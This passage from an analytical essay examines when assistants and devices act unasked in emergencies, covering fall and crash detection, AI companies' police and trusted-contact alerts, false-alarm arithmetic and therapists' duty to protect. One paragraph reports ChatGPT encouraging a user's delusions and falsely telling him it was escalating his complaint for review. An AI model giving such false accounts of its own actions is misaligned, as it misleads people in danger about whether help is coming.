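Requiring a report takes less of the user's attention than a prompt and leaves the assistant free to work. SpotMe kept a log that participants could open to see what it had noticed, what it had considered doing and why it did or didn't step in. The log included some occasions when it had stayed silent, and all 16 participants said these entries helped them understand how it made decisions. Before seeing them, some had taken its silence for a delay. A similar record would let a user see that their assistant had noticed the unused subscription and decided not to mention it.

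People who understood the assistant's reasons didn't always agree with them. One participant saw why SpotMe had kept quiet but still wanted it to confirm that they had found the right place. Another told it, "Don't stay silent next time." A log is therefore most useful if the user can correct the assistant from within it, for example by tapping the entry for a canceled newspaper and choosing "never cancel news".

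Too many reports cause the same problem as too many prompts. Pochampally and colleagues recommend a running record of every file an agent touches, but caution that users may ignore a log that is too detailed. An assistant could list hard-to-reverse actions first, with the deadline for undoing each one, and put routine searches in a separate list that few people will open.

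## May an assistant act unasked when the user seems to be in danger?

The case for acting unasked is strongest when a user has collapsed, because they can't approve anything and may die if nobody acts. Some smartwatches can already call an ambulance when the wearer falls and doesn't respond. AI companies have also begun to alert relatives and police about what people tell chatbots. The watch's call is easier to defend than these alerts, because it follows a specific physical event, the wearer can stop it, and silence after a hard fall suggests that something is wrong. A chatbot company has to judge the danger from what someone writes, but the chatbot can usually ask a person who is still typing.

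### Watches and phones that call for help

A fall can be dangerous for an older person living alone even if it causes no injury. *A Feasibility Study of the Use of Smartwatches in Wearable Fall Detection* reports that 47% of older people who fall without injury can't get up, and puts the risk of death at 50% for people who lie on the floor for more than an hour. Some of these people were probably frail already, but lying there can itself lead to pneumonia, dehydration and hypothermia.

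iMore's *How to set up and use fall detection on Apple Watch* describes how the watch responds:

1. When it detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows an alert. The wearer can call for help or dismiss it.
2. If the wearer is moving, the watch waits for an answer.
3. If the wearer stays still for about a minute, a 30-second countdown begins, which the wearer can cancel.
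4. If nobody cancels, the watch calls emergency services.

Apple Watch fall detection turns on automatically for people 55 or over, so many wearers have agreed to it only by not turning it off.

Apple developed the Apple Watch's fall detector with more than 250,000 days of data from over 2,500 people, including residents of assisted living facilities, according to Popular Science's *The Apple Watch learned to detect falls using data from real human mishaps*. Apple warns that the watch can't detect every fall. When 25 young volunteers deliberately fell out of a wheelchair onto crash pads, an Apple Watch registered only 14 of 300 falls. The soft landings may explain some of the misses, but a detector set to avoid most false alarms from everyday movements will also miss some real falls.

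iPhones have a similar feature for car crashes, which uses motion sensors, GPS, air pressure and sound. It sounds an alarm, counts down for 20 seconds and then calls 911 with a recorded message. KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reports that dispatchers in Summit County received 71 automatic calls from ski areas one December weekend, and that none involved an emergency. In a single week the following month, by Entrepreneur's account, the center had 185 false calls from Apple devices. Skiers often didn't notice the alarm under their layers of clothing, as Android Authority explains. The countdown relies on the idea that people who don't cancel can't, and on the slopes that was usually wrong.

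The features have also helped people. Dispatchers in Vail got simultaneous calls from two phones whose owners had been in a car crash, and dispatchers in a neighboring county have helped fallen hikers whose watches called. Apple says the features have contributed to saving several lives and that updates have reduced mistaken calls. These reports don't include the number of false calls for each person helped. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* covers a related service, personal alarms for older people in the Czech Republic. Of 4,409 alarms, 16.6% needed a response and 55.3% were accidental. But people had pressed a button in all but 300 cases, so these figures are weak evidence about automatic detection.

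Strangers bear much of the burden of false calls, because a dispatcher handling one may take longer to answer a real emergency. In a Minnesota county with only one dispatcher on duty at a time, an official told Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* that staff had spent nearly 30 hours on false calls. Dispatchers often call back to check, but human checks take time too. *Comparison of dispatching after motor vehicle accidents* found that dispatching help in Essen, Germany, took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds when a service center relayed a car's emergency call, and 1 minute 39 seconds for other crash calls. The extra minute could matter after a severe crash, but it would matter much less to someone lying uninjured on the floor at home.

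### What AI companies do

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that privacy law in the United States and Canada allows companies to give users' data to the authorities in an emergency but doesn't require them to. This leaves AI companies largely free to set their own rules, and OpenAI has changed its rules repeatedly.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators originally looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm. Under an early policy that Gizmodo described, ChatGPT steered people who wrote about hurting themselves toward help. The policy also had human reviewers read conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to hurt others, and they could report an imminent threat to the police.

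In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can't read the teen's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers find signs of acute distress. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* adds that OpenAI might contact the police if it couldn't reach a parent and a life was in imminent danger.

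A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, led to further changes. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and a person reviewed it, but had not told the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. According to AI CERTs, citing the Wall Street Journal, nearly a dozen employees had urged the company to report the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that the company had since loosened its criteria for reporting users, who no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time, and that it would now report the attacker's account.

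According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026), automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the most worrying cases get a more thorough investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to other people.

On May 7, OpenAI announced a different arrangement for adults who may harm themselves. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can name one adult, who has to accept. If automated systems detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short notice that self-harm came up, without details of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, but that may be difficult, since Pulitzer Center's *Inside the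 OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up.

Anthropic reported at least two users to the police in 2026, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases. On a Friday in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that Anthropic's chief executive was his target. Anthropic called the police the following Tuesday. He later said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Six weeks after his messages, a Florida woman told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and then that she had a new gun. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She now faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Brinsa doesn't object to either report, but complains that Anthropic hasn't published who makes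 these decisions, how quickly, or by what standard.

Users can't rely on a chatbot to tell them whether anyone is reviewing their conversation. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes the chats of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Someone in danger who believed a message like that might stop looking for help elsewhere.

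### How often do the alerts work?

Little public evidence shows how accurate these alerts are. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many of the more than 200 referrals led to arrests or concerned a threat to a particular person. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027. OpenAI's referrals seem to outnumber urgent requests from governments, since its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from January to June 2026.

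Outside testers checked ChatGPT's alerts to parents for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on October 7, 2026. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and none of these conversations triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations did, which suggests that the system depends more on a user's history than on how serious a message is. Overall, 450 prompts triggered two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

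OpenAI disputed the test, saying that linking accounts can take hours to take effect, so most of the tests had probably ended before the alerts were active (*OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters). The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts during a crisis could wrongly believe that the alerts are already working. The test measured only missed alerts, so it can't show how often OpenAI alarms parents for no reason.

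### Why most alarms can be false

Few conversations involve a real emergency, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 100 out of a million conversations involve a real emergency, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 11 of every 12 alarms are false.

A countdown or human review can remove many false alarms. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 90% of people who aren't in danger cancel during a countdown, and that human reviewers dismiss 95% of false alarms but also 10% of real ones.

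| What happens after the detector | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert goes out at once | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| Countdown, and nobody in danger cancels | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| Countdown, and half of those in danger cancel | 45 | 100 | 31% | 55 |
| Human review | 81 | 50 | 62% | 19 |

A countdown works well for falls because an unconscious person can't cancel it. A person thinking about suicide may well cancel it because they don't want anyone to stop them, so the countdown would miss some of the people who most need help. For someone planning to attack another person, it would only be a warning that the police might come.

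Human review works better in this example, but it is slow and takes a lot of work. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, reviewers would need about 180 hours for every million conversations. A service with a billion conversations a week would need about 4,500 full-time reviewers. A company can reduce this workload by flagging only the clearest cases, but then it will miss more emergencies.

The example also makes the task look easier than it is, because it treats all other conversations alike. *ChatGPT Adds 'Trusted Contact' Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous* cites OpenAI's 2025 figure that 0.15% of weekly users expressed a risk of self-harm or suicide. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people a week. Few of them will be in immediate danger, but many will write much the same things as those who are, so a detector's false alarms will be concentrated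 among people who are already struggling, whom an unexpected alert may upset most. Song lyrics, crime novels and dark jokes can also look alarming.

False alarms don't rule out acting. When a life is at stake and the assistant can't ask the user, even a small chance of an emergency can justify a call. An 8% chance that a friend is in serious danger is a good reason to phone them, but a much weaker reason to send armed officers to their home.

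### The duty to protect

Therapists have faced the same problem for decades. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the state's highest court held in 1976 that therapists who know or should know that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the person or calling the police. Many other states have since adopted some version of this duty.

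The ruling is about danger to other people, so acting on it isn't paternalism. In *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend the duty to warn to the case of a patient who had killed herself, although therapists must still take proper care of suicidal patients. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for adults. It reports threats against others to the police but discloses self-harm only to a contact the user has chosen.

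An AI company may be the only one that knows about a threat, much as the therapist was almost the only person who knew. If a phone call could prevent a killing, doing nothing is hard to defend. But a therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge risk and can ask more questions, while a company's reviewer is reading messages from a stranger who may be writing a story.

Alerts can also harm the people they are meant to help. In the United States, an alert to the authorities may bring armed police to someone in a mental health crisis. By the Washington Post's count, about a fifth of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 showed signs of mental illness. This is a good reason to send a friend or a crisis counselor when either would do, although the figure doesn't show how often a visit to check on someone ends badly. A report can also lead to detention. Rijo describes a Brazilian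 farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days after OpenAI passed on his messages. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says that investigators received only his side of the conversation.

An alert to a user's family can reach the person causing the danger. Suppose a teenager writes about self-harm because a parent beats them. A notice to that parent could lead to another beating, even if it reveals nothing about the conversation. An adult can choose a trusted contact, but a controlling partner might insist on being chosen. A contact who was safe when chosen may also become dangerous later.

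People may also stop talking about their problems if they expect someone to report them. AI CERTs reports that several OpenAI reviewers worried about this in the Tumbler Ridge case. The best evidence comes from therapy, where the economist Griffin Edwards found in 2014 that homicides rose by about 5% in states that required therapists to warn of dangerous patients. This may be because patients said less or because therapists avoided patients who might be dangerous. States differ in many other ways, so the estimate is uncertain. Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbot alerts have the same effect. It could be smaller, because many users don't know about the alerts, or larger, because people often tell a chatbot things they won't tell anyone else.

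Crisis lines partly address these objections. Counselors on 988, the American suicide and crisis line, try to agree on a plan with the caller first, and send emergency services without consent only as a last resort. The agency that funds the line has said fewer than 2% of calls lead to an emergency response. A chatbot could likewise ask directly about suicide, offer to connect the user to a counselor, and help them write to a friend, all of which leave the decision with the user.

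### What a chatbot alert lacks

| | Fall detection | Trusted Contact | Police report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A hard fall, then about a minute without movement | Writing that suggests a serious risk of self-harm | Writing that suggests an imminent and credible risk to others |
| Prior consent | The wearer turned it on or left it on | The user named the contact | None beyond accepting the company's policies |
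| Chance to stop it | An alarm and a countdown | A warning, but no described way to stop a pending notice | None |
| Who finds out | Emergency services | One adult the user chose | The police |

The trigger is the hardest feature for an assistant to copy. A watch detects an impact followed by a lack of movement, so a wearer can understand in advance what will set it off. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk in conversations can be subtle and spread over many messages. Nobody can tell beforehand which remarks will together trigger an alert, so someone who wants to avoid one may say nothing.

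A company can more easily obtain consent through a feature like Trusted Contact. Like any standing permission, though, it doesn't cover people who never change their settings, and isolated people may have nobody to name. Turning it on by default wouldn't solve this, because the assistant would then have to pick the contact itself. It might choose the person the user messages most, who could be an abusive partner.

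Consent given in advance also doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the user later objects. Suppose a user names their sister as an emergency contact in January, then begs the assistant in June not to contact her. This resembles Odysseus ordering his crew to ignore his later pleas to be untied, but only if the user knew in January that a later refusal wouldn't count. Soft paternalism gives some support for contacting the sister anyway, because a person in an acute crisis may not be choosing freely and the crisis may pass. But it doesn't support continuing to report on the user once the sister knows the user is safe.

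An assistant with access to a user's phone, calendar and home could have a trigger nearly as clear as the watch's. A user who lives alone might tell it, "If I haven't touched my phone or opened the front door for 24 hours, call me, and if I don't answer, call my sister." The assistant wouldn't have to interpret anything the user wrote, and the user could stop the alert by answering the call. Most false alarms would come from long flights and flat batteries, and the assistant could check the calendar for flights.
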